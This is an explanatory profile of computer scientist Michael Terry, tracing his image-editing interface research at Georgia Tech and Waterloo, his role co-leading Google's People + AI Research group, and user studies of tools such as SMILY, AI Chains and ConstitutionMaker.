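# Michael Terry: from human-computer interaction at Waterloo to Google's People + AI Research group

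## Who is Michael Terry, and what posts has he held?

Michael Terry is a computer scientist who works in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study and design of how people use computers. He taught at the University of Waterloo in Canada for about ten years and moved to Google in December 2015. He later co-led Google's People + AI Research group (PAIR), which studies and builds ways for people to understand, use and control AI.

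HCI researchers usually test a system by watching people do tasks with it. They often run within-subjects studies, in which each participant tries every condition, such as the old tool and the new one, so that researchers can compare each person's results across conditions. Terry has applied these methods to large language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and respond to text with text. Much of his work at Google concerns the trouble people have writing effective prompts, the written instructions people give a model.

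That trouble connects Terry's career to AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI to produce intended outcomes without undesirable side effects. Developers usually align a model by training it until its answers fit the preferences of human raters or a written list of principles. Terry approached the problem through the interface. In *Interactive AI Alignment* (2023), Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues argued that a user and an AI also have to agree, during use, on what to do, how to do it and whether the result is right. They wrote about ordinary users with a specific goal, and mostly set aside deceptive AI and the wider field of AI safety.

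Other researchers have since adopted the idea. *SPEAR* (2026), a position paper on AI agents that plan and act for their users, extends the three-part scheme. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) applies the scheme to testing and argues that a model can score well for truthfulness but still leave its users with no way to check its answers, a problem that a test of the answers alone would not detect.

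### Education and the Waterloo years

Terry earned a bachelor's degree at Cornell, a master's at Florida Tech and, in 2005, a doctorate at Georgia Tech's College of Computing. Elizabeth Mynatt supervised his doctoral research on interfaces that help people work on several alternative solutions at once.

He then went to Waterloo, first as an assistant professor and later as an associate professor. His published biographies don't date either step. His teaching record begins with an undergraduate course on user interfaces in spring 2006, so he had started by the spring after he finished at Georgia Tech. VL/HCC's *Michael Terry*, his speaker profile for a 2024 conference on visual languages and human-centric computing, lists him as an associate professor before Google, so he was promoted before the end of 2015.

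According to the same profile, Terry and Edward Lank founded Waterloo's HCI Research Lab. Between 2006 and 2015, Terry taught the user interfaces course seven times and a course on HCI six times. He also taught graduate courses on interaction design, the usability of open-source software, and computer-mediated advertising. In 2012, Waterloo's mathematics student society, MathSoc, named him Instructor of the Year.

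His research in these years was largely about software with too many features and how people find the commands they need in it. Two of his doctoral students, Adam Fourney and Ben Lafreniere, wrote many of the papers with him. By late 2015 Fourney was at Microsoft Research and Lafreniere at Autodesk Research. Canadian public funds, a British visiting professorship from the Leverhulme Trust and a Google grant called a "Focus Award" each paid for part of the work. Google gave the grant before it hired Terry.

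Terry also founded or co-founded two companies while he was in academia. The more recent, in 2015, was WatchPop, which he started with Fourney and Kent Lyons. It delivered content to smartwatches and was a winner of a developers' contest for the Pebble watch.

His first day at Google, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, was 14 December 2015.

### What PAIR is

PAIR did not yet exist when Terry arrived. Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas announced it nearly nineteen months later, on 10 July 2017. Both were senior researchers at Google Brain, then one of the company's main AI research teams, and were known for their work in data visualisation. They wrote in *PAIR* (2017) that the group would study the "human side" of AI, and they divided its research by type of user.

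- Engineers and researchers build AI systems, and PAIR would look for tools and teaching materials that help them understand what they are building.
- Doctors, farmers, musicians and other professionals might use AI in their work, and the question was how it could support them.
- Everyone else would meet AI in ordinary products, which raised the question of how to make it inclusive.

The founders' main approach was to treat AI as a material to design with, as well as a technology. They compared it to computer graphics, where technical advances led to better pictures and also to new kinds of interface. Somebody with Terry's training would probably have agreed. On the same day they released two free tools, Facets Overview and Facets Dive, which let engineers look over the data they use to train a system. They reasoned that in machine learning a fault may lie in the data as easily as in the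 code, and that engineers had few good ways to inspect data.

The group was small at first, with 12 full-time staff led by Viégas and Wattenberg, according to Engadget's *Google's 'PAIR' project wants AI and humans to get along* (2017). Google's *Fernanda Viégas puts people at the heart of AI*, an interview from about 2020, also names Jess Holbrook, then a senior researcher in user experience, as a third founder. Terry was not a founder, and it is unclear when he joined. He was working with Viégas by 2019, when they and two co-authors wrote a paper on showing which regions of an image led a model to its answer. ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, lists it under *Terry, Michael*.

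Google PAIR's best-known product is probably the *People + AI Guidebook* (2019), a manual for product managers and user experience designers. Its six chapters follow the order in which a team develops a product, and each comes with a worksheet. An early chapter covers working out what users need before deciding what the system should optimise, and a later one covers how to introduce people to an AI system and prepare them for it to change over time. The advice draws on more than a hundred people from Google's product teams, the wider industry and universities.

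In the interview with Google, Viégas gave an example of the Guidebook in use. The Google Flights team had built an alert that told people when to buy a ticket, but users wondered why they should trust it. The designers consulted the Guidebook, discussed its advice on explanation with the engineers, and worked with them to redesign the feature so that it showed how the fare had changed over the past few months. Viégas said that people responded very well. This is Google's own account and includes no figures, but it shows the sort of problem PAIR was meant to address. In the case Viégas described, users needed a better explanation, which a more accurate forecast alone would not have provided.

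By 2023 PAIR's list of products was much longer. *Responsible AI at Google Research* (2023), by Dixon and Terry, describes AI Explorables, interactive online essays that teach ideas such as why a model can be confident and wrong. It also describes the Learning Interpretability Tool, which researchers use to examine a model's behaviour and look for faults, and a set of workshop activities for documenting datasets. PAIR developed the activities with another Google team, drawing on the experience of over 20 teams in the company. Dixon and Terry also mention PAIR's part in MakerSuite, a program for trying out ideas for AI products by writing prompts, which grew out of research by Terry and his colleagues.

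PAIR has moved within Google. It began as an initiative led by two people from Google Brain, with researchers from across the company. In May 2023, according to Dixon and Terry, it belonged to the Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology team in Google Research. By February 2026, Wattenberg's biography at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society listed it as part of Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory. Wattenberg was by then a Harvard professor and only a part-time member of the group. Terry's affiliation also changed, and the 2025 revision of the paper on interactive alignment lists him at Google DeepMind.

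### Who has led PAIR, and when

Several people have held leading posts in PAIR, under different titles. Viégas and Wattenberg led it when it launched in 2017. Viégas was still co-leading it, from London, in about 2020. Around 2021, Douglas Eck, a research director at Google Brain, was also one of its leaders.

The earliest firm date for Terry as co-lead of Google's People + AI Research group (PAIR) is 18 May 2023, when he and Lucas Dixon signed a post on Google's research blog as co-leads. He may have taken on the role well before then. VL/HCC's *Michael Terry*, for the October 2023 conference, describes him as a research scientist who co-leads PAIR, and the wording was the same a year later. MIT CSAIL's *Interactive Alignment and the Design of Interactive AI*, an undated notice for a seminar he gave on how alignment and interface design overlap, describes him the same way.

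Meredith Ringel Morris, a co-author of the paper on interactive alignment, was once director of the People + AI Research team, within Google Research's Responsible AI organisation. She later became director of post-AGI interaction research at Google DeepMind (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work). The dates of her People + AI Research directorship are uncertain, and it is unclear whether she overlapped with the two co-leads or, if so, how they divided the job.

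Information about Terry's posts is sparse after 2024, and as of December 2026 it is not known whether he still co-leads PAIR or what his title is. Lucas Dixon "previously" co-led the group, according to his Google Research page as it stood in June 2026, but Terry may not have stepped down at the same time. Terry's own Google Research page contained only a list of publications in July 2026, and no title or biography had been added by 6 November. He has continued to publish, and was one of 21 co-authors on a position paper about alignment between people and AI at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

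The group itself was still going in the summer of 2026, because one of Terry's closest collaborators was then managing part of it.

### Cai, Dixon and Wu

That collaborator is Carrie Cai, who in July 2026 was a senior staff research scientist at Google DeepMind and the manager and area lead for human-AI interaction in PAIR. Cai came to computing after a degree in human biology and a master's in education at Stanford, then took a doctorate at MIT in a group that designs user interfaces. The doctoral work was on "wait-learning", which gives people small things to learn in the idle moments of their day. Cai joined Google as an HCI researcher in October 2017, almost two years after Terry. Terry's conference profiles single out Cai as his collaborator in research on people and AI, and both are credited on most of the prompt-writing tools that came out of PAIR. Cai's 2016 paper on chains of very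 small tasks for people clearly resembles the pair's later work on chains of tasks for language models.

Dixon, Terry's co-lead, also co-wrote the five-author paper on interactive alignment. His doctorate was on automating mathematical reasoning. Before PAIR he was chief scientist at Jigsaw, a Google unit that deals with threats such as cyberattacks and online abuse. By June 2026 he was a director of research at Google DeepMind, leading work on AI that runs on a user's device and on models whose weights anyone can download.

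Dixon has also continued work close to Terry's without him. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), including Dixon, Viégas and Wattenberg, watched 11 mathematicians use AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for better solutions to a problem by repeatedly rewriting a computer program. The mathematicians ran more than 2,300 experiments over three months. The team found that the mathematicians typically could not state their full goal at the outset and worked it out by trying things and seeing what the system did. Bäuerle and colleagues describe this as closely related to interactive alignment, but their finding also raises a difficulty for it, because a user can hardly agree with an AI on what to do before knowing what that is.

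Tongshuang (Sherry) Wu is the only one of the three with a university post. Wu trained in HCI and language technology at the University of Washington and is now an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon's Human-Computer Interaction Institute, studying how people find faults in AI systems and work alongside them. Wu was first author of the 2022 paper *AI Chains*, written with Terry and Cai. *AI Chains* describes splitting a task into steps, giving each step to a separate run of a language model, and letting the user see and change what passes between steps.

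## What did he work on at Georgia Tech and Waterloo?

Before he joined Google, Terry worked mostly on image-editing software.

### One solution at a time

Terry got the idea for his dissertation from watching two young cousins play with GIMP, a free image editor. They would make a blue sphere, then try and undo one filter after another until they liked the result. Terry (2005) wrote in *Set-Based User Interaction* that some of the pictures were amazing, but that this process seemed the wrong model for creative work because the children had to keep probing the program to find out what it could do.

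The dissertation deals with ill-defined problems, which have no clear goal and no set method. A solution to one can be better or worse but never simply right. Such problems are common in architecture and in writing a paper. Experts often handle them by making several candidates and comparing them, and Terry claimed that ordinary software hinders this. A document can be in only one state at a time, a dialog box usually has a single preview, and anyone who wants a second version must stop to make a copy. So people tend to revise one version until it is good enough.

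He took his terms for the two ways of working from studies of car design by Ward, Sobek and their colleagues. They used "point-based engineering" for the typical American practice of choosing one precise design early and revising it until it worked. They called Toyota's approach "set-based engineering". Its engineers gave suppliers a range of acceptable values, looked at many prototypes and gradually dropped the weaker ones. Toyota's exhaust supplier built 10 to 50 prototypes, while competitors normally had one. Toyota also updated its drawings only after a part had worked in practice.

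The car researchers believed that this let Toyota make better cars faster and for less money. But Terry pointed out that a strategy is not the best one just because successful people use it. He also cited a mathematical proof that searching along several paths at once, and moving effort from poor candidates to good ones, tends to beat following one path at a time. The proof assumes, however, that the searcher can score every candidate perfectly, which nobody can do with an ill-defined problem.

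For his own evidence, he interviewed eight users of an image editor, seven of them experts, and then filmed them showing how they had solved a recent problem. One, a designer, had made eleven versions of a website. She laid out variations of small items, such as buttons, side by side on a large canvas, while her art director kept variations in separate layers of one image. The program could not manage variations stored in either way, so the two had to agree on their own system.

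Another participant had corrected the colours of newspaper photographs. She mostly worked on one version, dragging sliders back and forth and quickly pressing undo and redo to flash between the old and new images. An amateur artist was disappointed with a change he had just made but kept it because undoing it and trying something else was too much effort.

The artist's case supports Terry's claim best, because the difficulty of going back affected the picture. The newspaper case is weaker evidence, because people in that job might well work on a single version whatever the software allowed. Every correction loses some of the original image, so they try to make as few as possible.

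### How Side Views and Parallel Pies work

Terry's answer was the set-based interface, his term for one that helps a person create, compare and manage several alternative solutions at once. He built two tools to test the idea, and a task from his first study shows how they work. A person gets a photograph of a flower and a recoloured copy, and has to make the photograph match the copy. The person can use three filters, one for colour balance, one for hue, saturation and lightness, and one for brightness and contrast.

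In an ordinary editor, the person opens the hue filter, drags a slider and watches one preview change. Side Views adds a row of small previews to each slider, sampled across its range, so the person can immediately see which hues won't work. Clicking the most promising preview narrows the row to the values around it. The saturation and lightness rows also update to show each of their settings combined with the new hue. The photograph doesn't change until the person applies the filter.

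Suppose two hues both look plausible. Ordinarily the person would have to duplicate the photograph, open the filter again and find the second setting. With Parallel Pies, one button copies the photograph, applies the filter to the copy and puts the result in the same window. The window divides like a pie, with a different version in each slice. Dragging the centre of the pie to one side shows more of one version, and another button applies a filter to several versions at once.

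### What the studies found

Terry predicted that such tools would help people produce more alternatives and reach a good solution in less time and with less mental effort. He had little earlier evidence for this. Researchers had been proposing better undo, history and preview tools for over 20 years, but only eight of the 40 papers he surveyed reported a user study, and only two of those were comparative.

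He ran two controlled within-subjects studies. Each participant did four five-minute tasks, one with Side Views, one with Parallel Pies, one with both and one with neither. In the first study, 24 people corrected the colours of flowers, and the software calculated how far each result was from the target. Ten of them returned for the second study and recoloured a watch to suggest each of the four seasons, and four judges rated the designs. Most participants were very familiar with this kind of work, and reported using Photoshop for 10 to 15 hours a week on average.

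Parallel Pies had the larger effect on how people worked. These are the averages per task:

| Measure | Flowers, without Parallel Pies | Flowers, with | Watches, without | Watches, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image states visited | 9.7 | 9.4 | 9.7 | 9.5 |
| Separate branches explored | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Versions to choose from at the end | 2.1 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 5.9 |
| Returns to an earlier state | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
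| Quality score (lower is better) | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.53 |

People made about the same number of changes with or without Parallel Pies, but with it they spread those changes over more branches. In the flower study, the quality of the designs did not differ significantly. In the watch study, the judges rated designs made with the tool lower. Terry attributed this to people spending too much of their five minutes starting new versions and too little improving any one of them.

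Terry also reported "more optimal" solutions in the flower study, meaning that people reached their best images in fewer operations, 3.8 on average instead of 5.2, though the images were no closer to the target.

In the flower task, Terry had made each target by changing the colour balance first and the hue second. Participants usually changed the hue first, after which the colour balance filter could no longer correct the result. A better approach would have been to make several versions with different colour balances and try hue shifts on each. Parallel Pies makes this kind of branching easy, but participants still had to work out where it would be useful, and none of the 24 discovered this approach.

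Side Views had no measurable effect on quality or speed in either study. Terry wrote that people moved the sliders about half as much when they had it, but two of the dissertation's tables give the slider figures the other way round, probably because the column headings were swapped. He thought the filters were so simple, and the single preview so quick, that people without Side Views could make up for its absence by dragging the sliders. He suggested that novices, or people using filters with less predictable settings, might gain more from it.

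In the watch study, Parallel Pies raised people's ratings of mental demand from 21 to 32 out of 100 but halved their frustration, from 24 to 12. The flower study showed no such difference. Only ten people worked on the watches, and Terry compared them on many measures, so I would treat the smaller effects, including the drop in quality, as tentative.

In the flower study, 96% of participants rated the button for creating a new version as useful. In the watch study, 80% did, even though their designs had scored worse with it.

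To find out why, Terry had two pairs of people work on the watches together, thinking aloud, with ten minutes per task. Side Views helped them in ways the earlier measurements had missed. The participants dismissed a whole filter after one look at its previews (the results were all "mud", one said), noticed effects they had not been looking for, and pointed at previews to explain to each other what they wanted. One participant complained of "too much color on the screen at once". When Terry told them that exploring widely could lead to worse results, they insisted they would still rather have the choice. He expected the loss of quality to disappear as people got used to Parallel Pies, but the dissertation does not include a longer study to test that. He concluded that he had found no support for his prediction of better solutions in less time.

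### ingimp

Terry returned to the subject of alternatives at least once at Waterloo. His university page lists him as the last of seven authors on a 2015 paper about GEM-NI, a system for creating and managing alternatives in generative design. But much of his work there started from the more basic question of what people do with complicated software.

In *Usability in the wild*, the University of Waterloo Computer Science Club's notice for a talk he gave in 2007, Terry asked how many monitors a typical GIMP user had, how large their images were and how many layers the images contained. Nobody really knew, so he built ingimp, a version of GIMP that recorded how people used it. He already knew the program well. He told Constant, an arts organisation, in an interview that he had earlier written JGimp, an extension that let him use GIMP as the engine for experimental interfaces.

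ingimp logged every command that changed an image, along with each undo and redo. It also recorded details of the user's computer, such as its operating system and screen resolution, and summaries of the images, such as their size and number of layers. At the start of a session it invited users to type a few keywords about what they planned to do, which they could skip. When they closed the program, it sent the log to the project's server.

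Each installation had a random ID number, so the researchers could follow one person's use over time without knowing their name. They also published all the data on the project's website. *Ingimp* (2008), a paper by Terry and four co-authors, calls this approach "open instrumentation". Users could check what the project was collecting, but anything they typed as a keyword also became public.

By October 2008 ingimp had collected 5,000 logs from more than 800 people, according to a conference talk notice, FSOSS's *Painting a Picture* (2008). Many of them had probably only been curious. In *Characterizing Large-Scale Use of a Direct Manipulation Application in the Wild*, Lafreniere, Bunt and colleagues (2009), with Terry as last author, analysed two years of logs and kept only the 211 people who had used the program and saved an image on at least two days. On average, these people used 34 of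 nearly 500 commands overall and about nine in a session. They also differed in which commands they used, and the vast majority of commands were each used by no more than 10% of them. The median session contained six minutes of active work.

These were very different users from the experts in Terry's dissertation. They were also not a random sample, since many had heard of ingimp through the technology site Slashdot or GIMP's French website. And researchers could not tell from the logs why people did things. Terry gave an example in *Ingimp's tools may improve FOSS usability*, an article on Linux.com. If many users pressed Ctrl-D, which duplicates an image in GIMP, and immediately closed the duplicate, a researcher might assume they had mistyped. An interview might reveal that they were used to Photoshop, where the same keys deselect an object. He therefore wanted to combine logs with ordinary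 usability tests.

Lafreniere's dissertation, *Task-Centric User Interfaces*, started from a similar finding, that people reasonably use complex software for short jobs that need only a fraction of its features. It proposed interfaces that bring together the commands and instructions for one task. Lafreniere, Bunt and Terry (2014) tested the idea in *Task-Centric Interfaces for Feature-Rich Software* and found that it helped people avoid the difficulties of exploring the full interface on their own. Terry's dissertation had tried to make exploration easier, while this work reduced the need for it, which was often better for these users.

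### Query-feature graphs

Someone with a short task may know what they want to do but not what the software calls it. For example, GIMP has no command called "black and white", but the relevant commands include "desaturate", "grayscale" and "channel mixer". *Query-Feature Graphs* (Fourney, Mann and Terry, 2011) described a way to match users' words to the software's terms automatically, using web pages where people explain to each other how to do such tasks.

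They first collected common searches about a program from search engines' autocomplete suggestions. They then listed the program's features, mostly from the files that hold the text of its menus and messages. For GIMP they used a list of 830 commands from the ingimp project.

To link a search such as "gimp convert to black and white" to commands, their system ran it through Google, took the top eight pages and picked out the most relevant passage of about 300 words from each. It then looked for command names in the passages and gave each command a score:

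score = n × log(D / d)

In this formula, n is the number of passages that mention the command, D is the number of pages in a larger collection about the program, and d is the number of those pages that contain the command's name. If "grayscale" and "save" each appeared in five passages, "grayscale" would score higher because "save" appears on many more pages in the collection. For the black-and-white search, the top five results were channel mixer, grayscale, desaturate, channels and decompose. Four of these are commands that make an image black and white or help to do so, and "channels" is close but not correct.

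The team tested the method on 20 searches for each of five systems: GIMP, the drawing program Inkscape, the browsers Firefox and Chrome, and Amazon's Kindle. The first result was relevant 63% of the time, compared with 31% for a simpler method that matched words in the search to words in command names. The top ten results contained everything needed for a complete solution in 77% of cases, compared with 46% for the simpler method. An expert judged the quality of the links against solutions the team had written. The figures do not show whether people would work faster, and the interfaces Fourney and colleagues proposed were still hypothetical. The method also ignored the order of steps, so a search about drawing a circle could list the command for tracing an outline before the one for selecting the circle.

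One proposed interface was a tooltip (the small box that appears when the pointer rests on a command) that would list what people use the command for. The tooltip for GIMP's "ellipse select" would mention drawing a circle, curving text and correcting red eye. *QFRecs* (Khan, 2015), a University of Manitoba thesis, later used the graphs to recommend commands.

### False feedforward

This kind of tooltip and Side Views are both examples of feedforward, information in an interface that shows what an action will do before the user takes it. Vermeulen, Luyten and colleagues (2013) described feedforward as a powerful way to bridge the "gulf of execution", the gap between having a goal and knowing how to achieve it with a given system. According to *Fortunettes*, another paper on the subject, designers usually provide feedforward only through labels and tooltips.

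Labels can mislead, however. Fourney and colleagues also used their graphs to match commands between programs, and when they looked for Inkscape's equivalent of GIMP's "crop", the top result was "Crop marks". Crop marks are printed lines that show where to trim a sheet of paper, so someone who wanted to crop a picture could easily choose the wrong command.

Lafreniere, Parmit Chilana, Fourney and Terry (2015) took up this problem in *These Aren't the Commands You're Looking For*. They called it "false feedforward", meaning cues that give users the wrong idea of what a command will do. False feedforward is in one way harder to deal with than the vocabulary gap that Fourney had worked on, because people who think they have found the right command have no reason to search for another.

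## What did he build and test at Google with Carrie Cai and Tongshuang Wu?

Most of Terry's experiments at Google concern people who can see that an AI's answer isn't what they wanted but have no good way to correct it. An early one, led by Carrie Cai, was about medical images.

### Searching for similar tissue

Pathologists examine tissue under a microscope, often to diagnose cancer. In a difficult case, they may look for similar images from past patients whose diagnosis is known. A computer can find such images, but it may match them on a large, irrelevant patch when the doctor cares about one small gland. *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) describes a search tool, SMILY, that lets the doctor correct this. Terry was the last of the paper's eleven authors.

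SMILY used a general-purpose image network rather than one made for pathology. The network turned each image into 128 numbers that worked like coordinates, placing similar images close together. A search returned the images nearest to the doctor's own. SMILY's three controls moved the starting point of the search without changing the network.

- **Region:** the doctor crops the image to the part that matters, and SMILY searches with the crop.
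- **Example:** the doctor picks a few good results, and SMILY averages their coordinates and searches from there.
- **Concept:** the doctor moves a slider to ask for more or less of a feature, such as fused glands.

To make the sliders, two pathologists marked which features appeared in 100 images. For each feature, the team fitted a flat boundary between the coordinates of images that had it and images that didn't. The direction at right angles to that boundary, V, leads towards more of the feature. If q is the doctor's image, setting the slider to +0.5 gives a new starting point:

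q′ = q + 0.5 × V

About 20 marked images were enough to find nearly the same direction as the full set.

The team first checked that the controls worked. Pathologists rated how much of the wanted feature the results contained, without knowing which results came from using the controls. On a seven-point scale, cropping raised the average rating from 2.8 to 5.3, examples raised it from 2.8 to 4.6, and sliders raised it from 2.6 to 5.4.

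Twelve pathologists then each assessed six prostate images that earlier pathologists had disagreed about. They used SMILY for three and an ordinary grid of similar images for the other three. They rated the images they found with SMILY as more useful for diagnosis (4.7 out of 7, versus 3.7). They also trusted SMILY more, rating its capability at 6.0 versus 4.7 for the grid. All twelve preferred SMILY.

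The doctors' accuracy did not change significantly, though a study this small could easily miss a modest difference. The controls raised doctors' trust without any sign of improving diagnosis, which isn't obviously a good thing in medicine. Some participants felt surer of a diagnosis when each refinement brought up more images that fitted it, but a doctor who keeps asking for images of fused glands will tend to get them. One participant worried about "injecting too much of my interpretation". Cai and colleagues found no evidence of worse decisions but named confirmation bias as a risk.

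The participants also used the controls to find out whether a surprising result was the computer's mistake or their own. They would crop out the gland they suspected of misleading the search and try again. Cai and colleagues suggested that this kind of testing could complement automatic explanations of what a model is doing. Terry also worked on such explanations, and ML Anthology lists him as a co-author of XRAI (2019), the method for finding the image regions behind a model's answer, and Guided Integrated Gradients (2021), a method for reducing noise in explanations. Andrei Kapishnikov was first author of both.

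### From PromptMaker to Google AI Studio

Large language models let people try out a new use of AI by describing it in a prompt. *PromptMaker* (Jiang, Olson and colleagues, 2022), which lists Terry and Cai as the last two of its seven authors, describes a tool for doing this. Users could write a prompt freely or fill in rows of examples, such as English phrases and their French translations, which the tool joined into a prompt. They then tried the prompt on new inputs. The tool ran on a Google model with 137 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which followed prompts about as well as OpenAI's GPT-3.

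The team held a workshop with three engineers in March 2021 and interviewed eight designers and other staff during a three-week project that August. Participants liked being able to test an idea without first finding a machine-learning engineer to build it. One thought it made the work "maybe four times as fast", but the team did not time anyone or compare PromptMaker with another tool. Another learned what the model could do by trying to make it identify scientific methods, which it couldn't do reliably, then define words, which was too easy, and finally invent game characters, which was about right.

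The participants also had trouble turning a goal into a prompt, finding good examples, working out why a prompt had failed, and telling whether a change had improved it.

Google launched MakerSuite at its I/O conference in 2023. It drew on Terry's research, but *Responsible AI at Google Research: User Experience Team* also credits that team's sessions with users and designers.

Google probably developed MakerSuite directly from PromptMaker, although neither that account nor MIT CSAIL's notice of Terry's seminar mentions it. Google later changed MakerSuite's name to Google AI Studio, and its guide to AI Studio describes "freeform" and "structured" prompts, the same two kinds that PromptMaker offered.

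Terry and his colleagues kept making tools for trying out ideas. MobileMaker (2024) put prototypes on phones, where testers could revise them in ordinary language. According to the paper's abstract, a study with 16 people suggested that this helped them discover unusual inputs and misunderstandings. But it may also have led them to suggest only changes the tool could make.

### AI Chains

When a long prompt fails, the user sees only the prompt and the answer, and has to guess what went wrong in between. In *AI Chains* (2022), Wu, Terry and Cai proposed chaining several runs of a model, with each run's output becoming input to the next, so that users could see the intermediate steps. Wu did the work as an intern at Google.

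They borrowed the idea from crowdsourcing, in which an organiser divides a big job into small ones for many workers. They expected it to help because models at the time were bad at reasoning through several steps, often repeated themselves in long texts and were sensitive to the wording of a prompt. After looking at 73 demonstrations of language models, they picked out eight simple operations that a model could probably manage in one run, such as sorting an input into categories, listing ideas or rewriting a sentence.

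Their main example starts with some blunt feedback on a talk by someone called Alex. It complains that Alex's slides have too much text, that the talk has no clear structure and that Alex doesn't engage the audience. The user wants a friendly review with suggestions for each problem. When Wu and colleagues asked for this in a single prompt, the model wrote a mostly impersonal paragraph that lacked concrete suggestions for all three problems. The chain has three steps:

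1. **Split.** The model turns the feedback into a list of three problems.
2. **Suggest.** The model takes each problem in a separate run and lists ways to fix it. For "too much text", it suggests using more graphics or bullet points. Because the runs are separate, the suggestions for one problem can't influence the others.
3. **Compose.** The model turns the problems and suggestions into one friendly paragraph.

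A flow chart shows the whole chain, and the user can open any step. If one of the suggestions for Alex is poor, the user can delete or rewrite it before it reaches the third step. The user can also change the prompt for a single step, or add, remove and reconnect steps.

Splitting the task has drawbacks. The third step never receives the original feedback, so anything the first step misses is lost. Wu and colleagues also noted that some problems should be considered together. A speaker who is both dull and too quiet may need different advice from one with only one of these problems.

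#### The experiment

Wu and colleagues recruited 20 people at a large software company. Half had written prompts before, and the rest had only seen demonstrations. Each person did one of two tasks, once with a ready-made chain and once with a single text box. One task was Alex's review. The other was to make at least ten English–French flashcards for a trip to Paris, as varied as possible and suited to the person's own plans. Both interfaces used the 137-billion-parameter version of Google's LaMDA and came with prompts that the researchers knew worked reasonably well.

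Participants rated the two interfaces on seven-point scales, and the software recorded what they did:

| Measure | Text box | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Helped me think through the task | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Gave me control | 4.5 | 6.2 |
| Felt collaborative | 4.6 | 5.7 |
| Result matched the goal | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Runs repeated with nothing changed | 51% | 36% |
| Edits that refined the model's text | 41% | 77% |

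The chain also scored 5.4 for transparency, significantly higher than the text box. Two people who hadn't taken part compared each participant's two results without knowing which was which. One preferred the result made with the chain 85% of the time, and the other 80%. The chain took an average of 14.6 minutes and the text box 12.4, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The last two rows of the table help explain the ratings. With the text box, people often just reran the model or discarded its answer. With the chain, they could find and fix the step that had gone wrong. Several also discovered uses for the model that they had missed. Four of the ten people making flashcards in the text box wrote the English sentences themselves and used the model only to translate them, whereas the chain had a step for suggesting situations a traveller might face.

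The chain also kept people on task. Five of the 20 participants strayed from the task while using the text box. One got so interested in a sentence about a suspicious man that they began trying to get the model to write a story about him. But three participants said they preferred the text box for trying things out. Nine found the chains more complicated to learn, and four were unsure how a change in one step would affect the final result.

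The experiment had only ten people on each task, all from one company. The researchers had also designed the chains in advance, so some of the benefit may have come from being given a sensible plan. At the end, 15 participants suggested a change to their chain and 11 got one working, but nobody had to build a chain from scratch.

LaMDA is also long out of date. A 2026 model could very likely write a good review for Alex from one prompt, so the 82% figure is weak evidence of how much chaining would improve quality today. The findings about control are more likely to last, because people still need a way to find and correct mistakes in the middle of a long task.

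#### From chains to agents

Wu also led the work on PromptChainer, a visual program for building chains. Arawjo, Swoopes and colleagues (2024) note in *ChainForge* that PromptChainer came before Langflow, Flowise and Microsoft's PromptFlow, three programs for building applications from linked model runs. Their own program, ChainForge, uses linked prompts for testing. A user can put one prompt template inside another and send every combination to several models at once.

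The problem is harder with an AI agent because it can choose its steps as it goes, whereas Wu's participants knew the steps before they began. *Inkitiate* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a digital canvas on which people give an agent tasks by writing and drawing. Eight people tried an early version that showed nothing until the agent had finished. One of them asked for pictures of cats and got the wrong breeds. She wanted to see, while the agent was still working, how it had understood her, so that she could stop it or change the request.

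The finished version shows the agent's interpretation, the materials it is using and its progress. Users can answer its questions or stop it. Wang and colleagues cite *AI Chains* as one of several earlier systems that let people inspect a model's work or step in. They seem to have borrowed the general idea from this research rather than Wu's interface itself.

### ConstitutionMaker

Correcting one answer does not stop a chatbot from making the same mistake in the next conversation. In *ConstitutionMaker*, Petridis, Donsbach and colleagues (2023), with Terry and Cai again as the last two authors, tried to make corrections last by turning them into written principles. ConstitutionMaker adds these principles to the chatbot's prompt without training the model. Its name comes from Constitutional AI, a method in which a model rewrites answers that break a list of principles and developers then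 train it on the rewrites.

At each turn, the chatbot offers three possible replies. The user can praise any of them ("kudos"), criticise it ("critique") or edit it ("rewrite"). For praise and criticism, the program suggests three reasons, or users can write their own. A language model, which the paper does not name, then turns the feedback into a principle.

For example, one participant told a travel chatbot about a week's holiday in Japan, and it immediately produced a seven-day itinerary. She wrote that the reply ignored the user's interests. The program turned her criticism into a rule that the chatbot should ask what people are interested in before it plans their trip. She felt the rule expressed her point better than she could.

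Fourteen people who had written prompts before worked on two chatbots, one for holidays and one for meals. They spent 20 minutes with ConstitutionMaker and 20 with a simpler version, which showed one reply at a time and required them to write the principles themselves. They wrote an average of 6.8 principles per chatbot with ConstitutionMaker, compared with 4.4 with the simpler version. On seven-point scales, they rated ConstitutionMaker's principles as better at guiding the chatbot (5.8 against 4.0) and the work as less mentally demanding (3.0 against 5.2). Twelve of the fourteen preferred ConstitutionMaker.

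People using the simpler version mostly wrote rules to stop bad behaviour. With ConstitutionMaker, they more often praised something they liked, and 40 of their 95 principles came from praise. Seeing several replies seems to have helped. One participant noticed that only one of three replies mentioned whether a hike suited young children, and said that with a single reply she sometimes didn't know what she was missing. In his dissertation, Terry had argued for showing alternatives for much the same reason. But the simpler version lacked both the multiple replies and the feedback buttons, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

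Some of the principles were too narrow. One participant praised the holiday chatbot for asking about his budget, and the resulting rule led it to ask only about budget. People could also contradict themselves with either version. Another participant told the chatbot to give at least ten recommendations and later, wanting a decision, told it to give just one. The chatbot then alternated between the two instructions.

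Petridis and colleagues measured how well people thought their principles worked, but not how reliably the chatbot followed them. They acknowledged that a model may "forget" older principles as the list grows, and suggested that using the principles to train the model might help.

### Gensors

When all the principles are in one prompt, it is hard to tell which of them is working. Liu, Fiannaca and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Gensors* by checking each principle separately. Terry and Cai were again the last two authors. It is Terry's most recent paper on Google Research's list.

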